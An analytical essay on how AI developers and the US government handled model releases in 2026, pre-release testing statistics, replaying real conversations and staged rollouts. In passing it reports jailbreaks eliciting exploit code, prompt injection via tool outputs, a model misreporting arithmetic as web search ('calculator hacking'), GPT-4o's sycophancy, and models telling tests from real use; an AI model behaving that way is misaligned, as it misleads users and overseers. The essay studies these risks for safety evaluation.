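That worry had already led Anthropic to withhold a model from the public. On 7 April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to just over 40 organisations, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. The model could find software flaws and write code to exploit them, succeeding on the first attempt in 83.1% of cases. Eleven of the organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for fixing software before attackers had similar tools. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, expected other companies to release comparable models within six to 18 months.

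Graham also said that Anthropic had never formally planned to make this version generally available. The company had no public launch date, so we can't measure the hold against an earlier plan.

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which went to a small group of vetted users on the same day. Fable 5 passes risky requests, such as those about hacking or dangerous biology, to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic writes that in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams. By adding staff, a company can shorten a review without doing less work.

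Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. Researchers at Amazon had found prompts that led it to identify flaws in software and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Fortune (2026) cites reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials on Thursday 11 June, and that officials were also concerned about unauthorised Chinese access.

On the Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down and then gave it 90 minutes to do so, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). That evening the government imposed export controls that barred foreigners from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

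The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the company refused to help. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a person familiar with the administration's thinking said that Anthropic at first dismissed Amazon's report as "not a real issue", while a person close to Anthropic denied that it had refused to resolve the matter. The administration publicly blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

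Anthropic reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The company still trained a new filter, which blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless requests more often. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the government let over 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again in late June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic switched it off.

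### The American review process

By May 2026, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements with five developers to test their models before and after release. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined later.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government their most capable models up to 30 days before wider release. *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a draft had allowed 90 days and an early version would have made the review mandatory. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models qualify. The government also helps choose the "trusted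 partners" who get a model before the public does. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers still decide when to release a model.

The cut from 90 days to 30 is the clearest case here of a government shortening a review, although the review was still only a proposal. Neither Tom's Hardware nor WilmerHale gives a reason for the cut. WilmerHale describes the administration's usual approach to AI as "hands-off" and its goal as American dominance over China and other rivals. This suggests that officials didn't want to slow American companies. Nothing connects the cut to how many people were expected to use the models.

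OpenAI soon found that it had less control over timing than the order implied. It had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government asked it to start with a small group of partners instead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, puts the number at about 20. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that OpenAI sent officials the names of customers, that the officials responded, and that OpenAI planned two more weeks of human testing before the wider launch.

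News broke on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model. OpenAI released it the next day (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). The government's request delayed the public launch by 13 days. If OpenAI had kept to its plan, the four private firms would have had 23 days before the public launch instead of 36.

The administration reportedly finished the detailed framework for these reviews in early August but did not publish it. It was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and who may read it.

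Some critics consider the process too weak. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. It recommends that federally funded research centres assess the standards and that the government publish its criteria for trusted partners. Adam Gleave, who runs the safety research firm FAR.AI, said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". A voluntary review does not cover developers that decline to take part.

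Other critics think the government has taken too much power. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the process is voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, calls it an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their role in choosing partners against companies they are in conflict with. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. A White House official told Axios that the export controls were unrelated to that dispute.

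Both groups could be right, since a government can have the power to stop a release but lack a sound test for when to use it. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in Fable 5, yet the government forced the model offline over a narrow jailbreak. The British institute found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, but American officials cleared it. The comparison isn't exact, because OpenAI had worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, and Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, may have been slightly more capable than Sol. Still, test results alone don't easily explain both decisions.

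### Users, rivals, investors and officials

The table shows the evidence that each of four pressures affected these decisions. "Inferred" means the motive fits the circumstances, but nobody involved is on record as citing it.

| Decision | Users' demand | Rivals | Investors | Government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs GPT-4o's risk tests in one week, 2024 | Inferred | Inferred | Inferred | No known role |
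| OpenAI gives testers days with o3, 2025 | Inferred, though few people used thinking models | The reason insiders gave | Inferred | No known role |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Did not prevent the hold | Anthropic expected to be months ahead | No known role | Anthropic briefed officials |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5, June 2026 | Anthropic wanted its abilities widely available | Inferred | Inferred from its plan to sell shares | Helped to test the safeguards |
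| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic cited its many users in protest | Amazon, a partner that also develops AI, raised the alarm | No known role | Forced the withdrawal |
| OpenAI delays GPT-5.6's public launch by 13 days, June–July 2026 | OpenAI cited users' needs in objecting to such holds | No known role | No known role | Requested the delay |

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, makes the most direct case that commercial pressure shortens tests. She told Axios that companies have "extremely strong commercial incentives to launch fast", so they could easily rush any test that has to happen before release. The GPT-4o and o3 reports support her. But "commercial incentives" covers the first three columns of the table, and claim (b) is about only the first column.

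Mythos Preview is the nearest example of a sought-after model with no close competitor, the kind of case that could separate the effect of demand from that of rivalry. Anthropic kept it from the public, which suggests that demand alone doesn't force a release. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a week's delay costs a developer little if few customers would leave for a rival. The case is weak evidence, however, because Anthropic's stated reason was the model's danger, and OpenAI was already finalising a similar model, though it also planned to restrict access.

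Anthropic tested its model for the general public longer than the version for specialists. It gave specialists Mythos Preview in April and released a version with stronger safeguards to the public in June. If demand shortens testing, the public version should have had the shorter test. A larger audience includes more people who might misuse a model, so a developer that expects many users also has more reason to test.

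The earlier calculation left this out. It put the cost of a week's delay at n × m × v, where n people are choosing a chatbot, a share m of them would go to a rival, and each is worth v dollars. Suppose that another week of testing would also save the developer h dollars for each of those people, by preventing lawsuits, repairs and lost trust. The extra week is then worth it if

n × h > n × m × v, or simply h > m × v

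Under these assumptions, higher demand raises the cost of waiting and the cost of a mistake in the same proportion, so the number of people waiting doesn't affect the decision. In the earlier example m × v was $6, so the developer should keep testing if the extra week saves it more than $6 a person, whether one million people are waiting or two. Real developers have a reason to release sooner, because they don't pay for all the harm their models do. They also have a reason to be careful, since a fault can cost a developer all its sales of a model for 19 days, as Anthropic found.

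Much of the evidence of demand in 2026 also concerns businesses. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, a job that would have taken its engineers more than two months. Every, a media and software company, called Fable 5 the best coding model in the world. Customers like these give a developer a strong reason to launch, but their purchases aren't bottom-up adoption.

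Investors may have mattered too. Bove notes that Anthropic had recently filed to sell shares to the public and was racing OpenAI to do so. One could infer that this encouraged an early release of Fable 5 to show growth, but Bove infers instead that it gave Anthropic a reason to stay on good terms with the government, which could switch off its products.

The most direct evidence about the role of users is that OpenAI and Anthropic both cited demand when they argued for shorter or fewer holds. OpenAI wrote that holds like the one on GPT-5.6 keep the best tools from the users, developers and businesses "who need them". Anthropic objected to the recall of a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Both companies complied at first, then restored or widened access within three weeks. Officials may have moved faster because so many customers were waiting, but they gave other reasons.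 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests.

None of these cases shows that individual uptake shortened a test. OpenAI hurried some of its tests in 2024 and 2025, but competition is the only reason insiders reportedly gave. In 2026, the best-documented changes to release dates were delays caused by the government. Uptake may still have contributed indirectly, because rivals compete for users, so claim (b) is plausible but unproven.

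## What fast uptake means for testing before release

High demand increases the harm done by failures that a test misses, even if expecting that demand never shortens the test. Suppose one request in a million makes a model do something dangerous. If 10,000 people test the model with ten requests each, they probably won't send one that triggers the failure. If people send it 10 million requests a day after release, about ten a day will trigger it, some of them perhaps in settings the developer never planned for.

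### What a clean test leaves open

Suppose a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 tests. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons when some were reporting no deaths or complications from keyhole operations.

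After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If people then use the model 10 million times a day, it could fail up to 3,000 times a day. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that. To lower the upper bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety. If only 200 of the 10,000 tests imitated teenagers, the upper bound for teenagers is 1.5%, 50 times the bound for the full set of tests.

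Multiplying a failure rate by the number of uses treats each use as independent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) does the same and cautions that the calculation doesn't describe adversarial use. Someone who finds a way past a model's safeguards can publish it, and thousands of people can then cause the same failure on purpose.

A test can also miss failures if the method for spotting them is poor. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers who read that a treatment caused no harm to ask how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, how many patients took part and for how long. Developers often use a second AI model to grade the answers. If that model doesn't recognise a wrong dose, the test results won't show the error.

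Above all, the rule assumes that the tests resemble real use. They often don't, because people phrase requests in ways testers didn't think of. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times, without trying to trick the models they were testing. One question asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. The estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 model would give a harmful answer was about one in a million for the original question and one in five for the worst rewording.

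Testers who ask each question only once can also miss harmful answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a model from Meta, gave harmful answers to only 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when asked each one once. After being asked each question 10,000 times, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Other tests are harder than real use. Developers often collect prompts that earlier models handled badly, and failure rates on those prompts overstate how often ordinary users will see a failure.

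### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

A developer can learn more from a clean test by measuring how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this by estimating, for each test question, the probability that the model would give a harmful answer. They then looked at how the highest of these probabilities grew as they added questions. If Q(n) is the probability for the riskiest of n questions, they found that roughly

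log(1/Q(n)) = c × n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that they estimated from the ten riskiest test questions.

In a made-up example, the riskiest of 100 questions gets a harmful answer once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 gets one once in 10,000. The power of ten has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in questions, the riskiest of 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. The developer would have this warning even if it had never seen the model give a harmful answer.

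Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried the method on requests for help with dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That's accurate enough to tell a remote risk from a serious one, but too rough to predict how many incidents will occur.

The method assumes the test questions come from the same mix as the questions people will ask later. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, checked it on toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

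They show that a rare kind of input can cause this error. If such an input appears in one conversation in 100,000, a test of 900 questions will probably not include it, and the model's answers to ordinary questions may give no indication of how it will respond. A better formula can't supply the missing information. Schwarzer and Niekum instead trained models to make their failures easier to forecast. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60.

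Angell and colleagues reduced the number of answers needed to estimate how likely a model is to respond harmfully to a given question. They altered the model's internal activity to produce an unsafe version, sampled its answers and corrected for the change. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. But it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

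*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) covers even rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Its method splits a rare event into a series of more likely steps. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each give a combined chance of one in a billion. This method was often the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted for much more, an older method could do better because it tended to overestimate. A developer looking for catastrophic failures may reasonably prefer the older method, even though it raises more false alarms.

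Parulekar and Liu used very small models, and Jones and colleagues never checked a forecast for more than 500,000 questions, so a forecast for a chatbot that answers billions is still a long extrapolation.

### Tests for foreseeable use

The rare inputs that Schwarzer and Niekum describe are a problem partly because developers fail to imagine them. A developer that tests a model only for its stated purpose will miss uses it could easily have predicted. For example, surveys had already shown that people use chatbots at work without approval and that doctors consult them about patients. The table gives examples of what each kind of test might check.

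| Foreseeable use | Test for the stated purpose | Test for foreseeable use |
|---|---|---|
| Unapproved use at work | Is the summary of a contract accurate? | What happens to a client's data pasted in from a private account? |
| Use by minors | Is the answer suitable for an adult? | Is it suitable for a 14-year-old who hasn't given an age? |
| Medical advice | Are answers to general health questions correct? | Does the model recognise an emergency that the user describes vaguely? |
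| Use inside an agent | Does the model refuse a harmful request from its user? | Does it obey an instruction that a stranger hid in an email? |

Developers have started to publish tests of this second kind. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report for the August update of ChatGPT, includes the company's first separate tests for users under 18. On eating disorders, the new model, Sol, scored 0.81 out of 1 against the company's standards for teenagers and its predecessor scored 0.64, but OpenAI found no statistically significant differences in these tests. The scores don't show how often teenagers get a bad answer, because OpenAI chose difficult examples from real conversations.

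The same report includes tests of medical advice for patients and for clinicians. On the clinicians' test, Sol scored 54 out of 100, and an earlier model scored 38. OpenAI also tested known attacks that hide instructions in the output of connected tools. Sol resisted nearly all of them, but this doesn't show how well it would resist new ones.

Some failures appear only in long conversations, so OpenAI tested Sol with simulated users who talked about mental health and self-harm, basing each message on the model's last reply. In the self-harm conversations, 90.1% of Sol's replies complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the previous model. OpenAI saw no such decline when it tried Sol online, and it released the model while promising to investigate the difference.

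The simulated users were deliberately difficult, so the online trial may be the better guide to ordinary conversations. But an online trial can miss a rare harm, just as 10,000 clean tests can, and a death by suicide is irreversible. OpenAI therefore had more reason to settle this disagreement before launch than if it had been about, say, the model's tone.

### Replaying real conversations

A developer can test a new model on what people already do with the old one, so it doesn't have to foresee every use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply. An AI grader counts the bad replies to forecast how often the model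 will produce them after launch. Once the model is released, the researchers repeat the count on its real conversations to check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four models released between August 2025 and March 2026. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replaying conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts was right in seven. The typical replay forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

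Replay's advantage was smaller against a simpler forecast that assumed each kind of bad behaviour would be as common in the new model as in the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay had the lower error for 11 of 20 kinds of behaviour but was no better overall. Among the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, it had the lower error for eight. Replay is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the last one, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

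The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. They attribute most of this error to differences between their test system and the real one, which they have since addressed. They also found that replay would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

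A random sample of conversations includes some unapproved use at work, because employees use private accounts. But the study left out business accounts, people who don't allow OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files, so it would have missed an upload like Ms Wu's spreadsheet. Old conversations also can't show what people will try once a model can do more.

Agent sessions are harder to replay because a new model might delete a real file or send a real email during the test. Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code and examples of past responses, and tested it on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's staff. A third model that tried to tell real sessions from imitations did little better than chance.

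Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks. Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is useful evidence about a programmer's assistant, but OpenAI's staff probably don't use agents the way hobbyists used OpenClaw, with add-ons written by strangers.

Outside testers can't see private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's own data. WildChat's conversations date from 2023 and 2024, and a newer public collection might narrow the gap. For now, the developer has by far the best evidence about how its model will behave, and outsiders can only partly check that evidence.

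### What tests before release cannot show

Some harms, such as a nurse's growing reliance on a chatbot, take months to develop, and testing with more people can't reveal them sooner. If 10,000 people try a chatbot for a week, the developer has about 190 years of use in total but no data on anyone's second week. Replay has the same limit because it examines one reply at a time.

Even a test that looks directly for misbehaviour can be too short. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour test of Claude Mythos Preview before letting its staff use the model as an agent. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report, notes that this test did not catch the most concerning behaviours.

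Other harms depend on software that doesn't exist when the developer runs its tests. Nobody could test OpenClaw's add-ons, for example, until strangers had written them, and an employer may connect a model to a payroll system its developer has never heard of. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Claude Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use, but Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behavior.

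### Which harms can wait until after release

Testing can't find every harm, so a developer has to decide which harms to look for first. A practical approach is to test for severe and irreversible harms before release, and to monitor for frequent, mild and reversible ones after release.

| Harm | Can anyone undo it? | When to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective help with a biological weapon | No | Before release |
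| An agent sends confidential files to a stranger | No | Before release |
| Encouraging a teenager to self-harm | Often not | Before release |
| A wrong figure in a draft that somebody will check | Usually | In use, after a forecast |
| Refusing a harmless request | Yes | In use |

OpenAI similarly uses targeted tests for rare but severe risks and replay for behaviour common enough to appear in ordinary conversations. Replay can't measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a failure just below that limit would happen almost 50 times a day. A developer could tolerate that many clumsy refusals while it worked on a fix, but not that many people getting effective help with a weapon.

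Random sampling is impractical for the severe harms, because a developer would need 300 million tests without a failure to show that a failure happens less than once in 100 million uses. Testers therefore search for the worst case by attacking the safeguards or measuring what the model can do without them. If a model can't design a weapon even for a skilled attacker, the developer doesn't need to know how often people will ask it to. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because of the large increase in its capabilities, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. But a search can also miss failures, and Jones and colleagues point out that it can find others too rare to matter.

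Use after release provides far more evidence about mild harms than testing does. If a fault affects one use in 10,000, a chatbot with 10 million uses a day will show it about 1,000 times on the first day. OpenAI monitors Astra for misbehaviour whenever outside customers use it with tools. This should help it find such faults, but monitoring is less help with irreversible actions.

The main objection is that developers can't always tell the two kinds of harm apart in advance. Calculator hacking wouldn't harm someone splitting a restaurant bill, but a doctor might believe that the model had looked up a dose when it had only done a sum. At the rate Williams and colleagues measured, 10 million replies would contain about 3,500 cases, and the developer couldn't know which of them mattered.

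Developers could classify a fault by the worst result it could plausibly have in a foreseeable use, and treat doubtful cases as severe. Treating a mild fault as severe would lose them some time, but treating a severe fault as mild could lead to someone's death. By this standard, a model that misreports its sources needs testing on medical questions before release, even if most people never ask one.

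Developers can also make some harms reversible. If an agent's software keeps deleted files for 30 days, or holds each payment until the owner approves it, people can correct many of the agent's mistakes. The developer then has fewer actions to test exhaustively.

Almost any wrong answer could hurt somebody, so a developer that tried to rule out all such harm would never release anything. People would avoid the risk of bad medical answers but lose the benefit of good ones. Treating every doubtful case as severe is therefore workable only if the developer sets a standard beforehand, such as how many hours skilled testers must spend attacking the model and which results would stop the release.

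This answer also fails for harms that are both slow and hard to reverse. If doctors who rely on a chatbot gradually lose the ability to diagnose patients without it, no test before release could last long enough to show this. By the time the loss is obvious, many doctors may need retraining. The only option for the developer or the hospitals is to limit how many doctors use the chatbot until researchers have followed some of them long enough to see whether their skills decline.

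## What fast uptake means for releasing models in stages

In a staged release of a new model, an AI developer caps the number of users, chooses which signs of trouble to watch for, and waits long enough for them to appear. It admits more users only if the results meet a criterion it set beforehand. Otherwise, it carries out a rollback, withdrawing the new model and restoring the earlier one. A hospital also introduces a chatbot in stages if it lets only some of its doctors use it until researchers have studied those doctors.

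### From GPT-2 to trusted access

OpenAI tried an early form of staged release with GPT-2 in 2019. It published the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters in February to about 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. After publishing the third size in August, OpenAI expected to release the largest within a few months, but said misuse or a research partner's findings could change the plan.

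Anyone could download each size, so OpenAI could not limit the number of users or withdraw a size after releasing it. It also had little control over the schedule's effect. VentureBeat reported in August that five organisations had already replicated the model. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have a complete test case of staged release.

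Developers of closed models can control who uses them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses much security work. For vetted defenders, it refuses less and will write code that demonstrates a published software flaw. A smaller group that protects critical infrastructure gets GPT-5.5-Cyber, which will also try such code on a live system. OpenAI intends this version to be more permissive than GPT-5.5, but not much more capable. OpenAI verifies users' identity and monitors for misuse, and it expects to broaden access as those checks improve.

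A percentage rollout is simpler. For example, the developer gives a new version to a random 1% of users, then to 10%, then to everyone. The table compares the two OpenAI releases with a hypothetical rollout of this kind.

| Part | GPT-2, 2019 | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 2026 | Hypothetical chatbot update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | None on users, but smaller models came first | Vetted defenders of critical infrastructure | A random 1% of users |
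| Signs of trouble | Misuse, partners' research | Misuse, partners' feedback | Complaints, and checks on a sample of replies |
| Waiting period | Nine months in all | No published date | 14 days |
| Criterion for the next step | No finding or misuse serious enough to change the plan | Better checks on users and their work | No severe failures, and no increase in mild ones |
| Rollback | Impossible | OpenAI can cut off access | Return the 1% to the old version |

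Some stages in 2026 were very short. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public 13 days later. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to companies using its cybersecurity platform. *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (Hall, 2026) reports that Business and Pro customers started getting it a day later. A one-day stage can reveal overloaded servers, but it is too short to reveal a harm that takes a week to appear.

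Even that order of release frustrated subscribers who had to wait, and OpenAI reset their usage limits to compensate them, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. Complaints from paying customers put pressure on a developer to keep stages short, but they may not have shortened this one, since OpenAI may have planned the one-day gap all along.

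### How far a fault spreads before anyone sees it

Suppose that a harm takes D days to surface and that the number of users doubles every d days. Then

users when the harm surfaces = users at the start × 2^(D/d)

If the number of users doubles every seven days and a harm takes 14 days to surface, a product that starts with 10,000 users will have 40,000 before anyone can react. If the harm takes 60 days, the product will have about 3.8 million. With a cap of 10,000 users, the harm takes just as long to surface, but only 10,000 people are using the product in the meantime.

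The formula matters most for new products like OpenClaw. An established chatbot gains few users in two weeks, but an update can reach all its existing users almost at once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, according to the company's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If OpenAI had first given the update to 1% of those users, a fault could have reached about five million people instead of up to 500 million.

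### The price of a small stage

A small stage limits harm but also produces less evidence. By the rule of three, a developer needs about three million uses for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a million uses. Somebody must also notice the failure and report it. If p is the failure rate and q is the chance that someone reports a given failure, then

uses needed for a 95% chance of at least one report ≈ 3 / (p × q)

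The next table shows how long this takes for a one-in-a-million failure if each person uses the model ten times a day.

| People in the stage | If users report every failure | If users report one failure in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 days | 300 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 30 days |
| 1,000,000 | About 7 hours | 3 days |

A harm that takes two weeks to surface adds two weeks to each of these times.

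The average number of failures during the stage is the number of uses needed times the failure rate, which comes to 3/q. That means three failures if users report all of them and 30 if they report one in ten, regardless of how rare the failure is or how many people take part. Even three would be too many if the failures were deaths, so a staged release can't replace tests for severe and irreversible harms.

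The cap greatly reduces how many failures happen before anyone notices the harm. Over 14 days, 10,000 people would cause one or two of these one-in-a-million failures, while ten million people would cause about 1,400.

A developer can get some of both benefits by making each stage larger than the last. Two weeks with 10,000 people produce 1.4 million uses. If users report every failure, the developer can be fairly sure of seeing any that occurs more than once in 470,000 uses. Two weeks with 100,000 people then do the same for failures a tenth as common, after the developer has had a chance to fix the more common ones.

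These calculations assume that people in an early stage use the model as later users will. A random 1% of a chatbot's users should include teenagers, patients and careless employees in roughly the same proportions as the full user base. A group of vetted security firms lacks that mix, so months of trusted access may reveal little about how the model answers a 14-year-old.

### Two reversals of GPT-4o

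OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for flattery and went with the users' opinion. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and urge them to act on impulse. One of several changes in the update trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers.

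More users or a longer wait would not have helped much, because the user ratings OpenAI was watching improved as the model's flattery got worse, and people who enjoy flattery don't report it. OpenAI concluded that it should be willing to block a launch because of its testers' doubts, even when users' ratings are good. It also planned an optional early trial for people who want to give direct feedback, though such volunteers may be unusually fond of new models.

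The reversal was quick. OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also reversed its decision to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 that August. Many users protested, and within days the company restored the model for paying subscribers. GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for 15 months and some users had become attached to it, whereas the April rollback had returned people to a familiar model after less than a week.

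OpenAI had removed GPT-4o to simplify its product, not because it had found a new danger, so the protests don't show that it would have kept a dangerous model running. Anthropic did switch off Fable 5 for every customer in June 2026, but under a government order and only three days after release. A developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons after a year would have to deal with users who are just as attached, and with businesses that have built the model into their software.

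A developer needs a long stage to detect slow harms, such as doctors losing skills by relying on a chatbot, but a long stage also gives doctors time to become dependent on it. The cap on participants keeps that dependence manageable, because a hospital group can retrain 200 doctors in their old methods much more easily than 20,000. The developer can also keep the earlier version running and tell participants from the start that their access is temporary.

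### How long a developer can wait

Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, holding back a closed one does much less to prevent misuse. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long open-weight models take to catch up in cybersecurity. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report its score as 160, between GPT-5.4 (157), released in March, and GPT-5.5 (162), released in April. They caution that some models' scores come from only a few tests.

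*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an earlier paper from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts slightly older open models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute and Epoch AI used different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure doesn't mean the gap has widened again.

The gap is smaller for general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it as the age of the first public closed model to match the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December, and it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists earlier estimates of about three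 months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, so the overall gap has not clearly narrowed.

Raschka counts from the day a closed model became public, and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A developer that starts a hold when it finishes a model may therefore have more than 93 days. But a closed rival can make the hold useless sooner, and the developer doesn't know how long it has.

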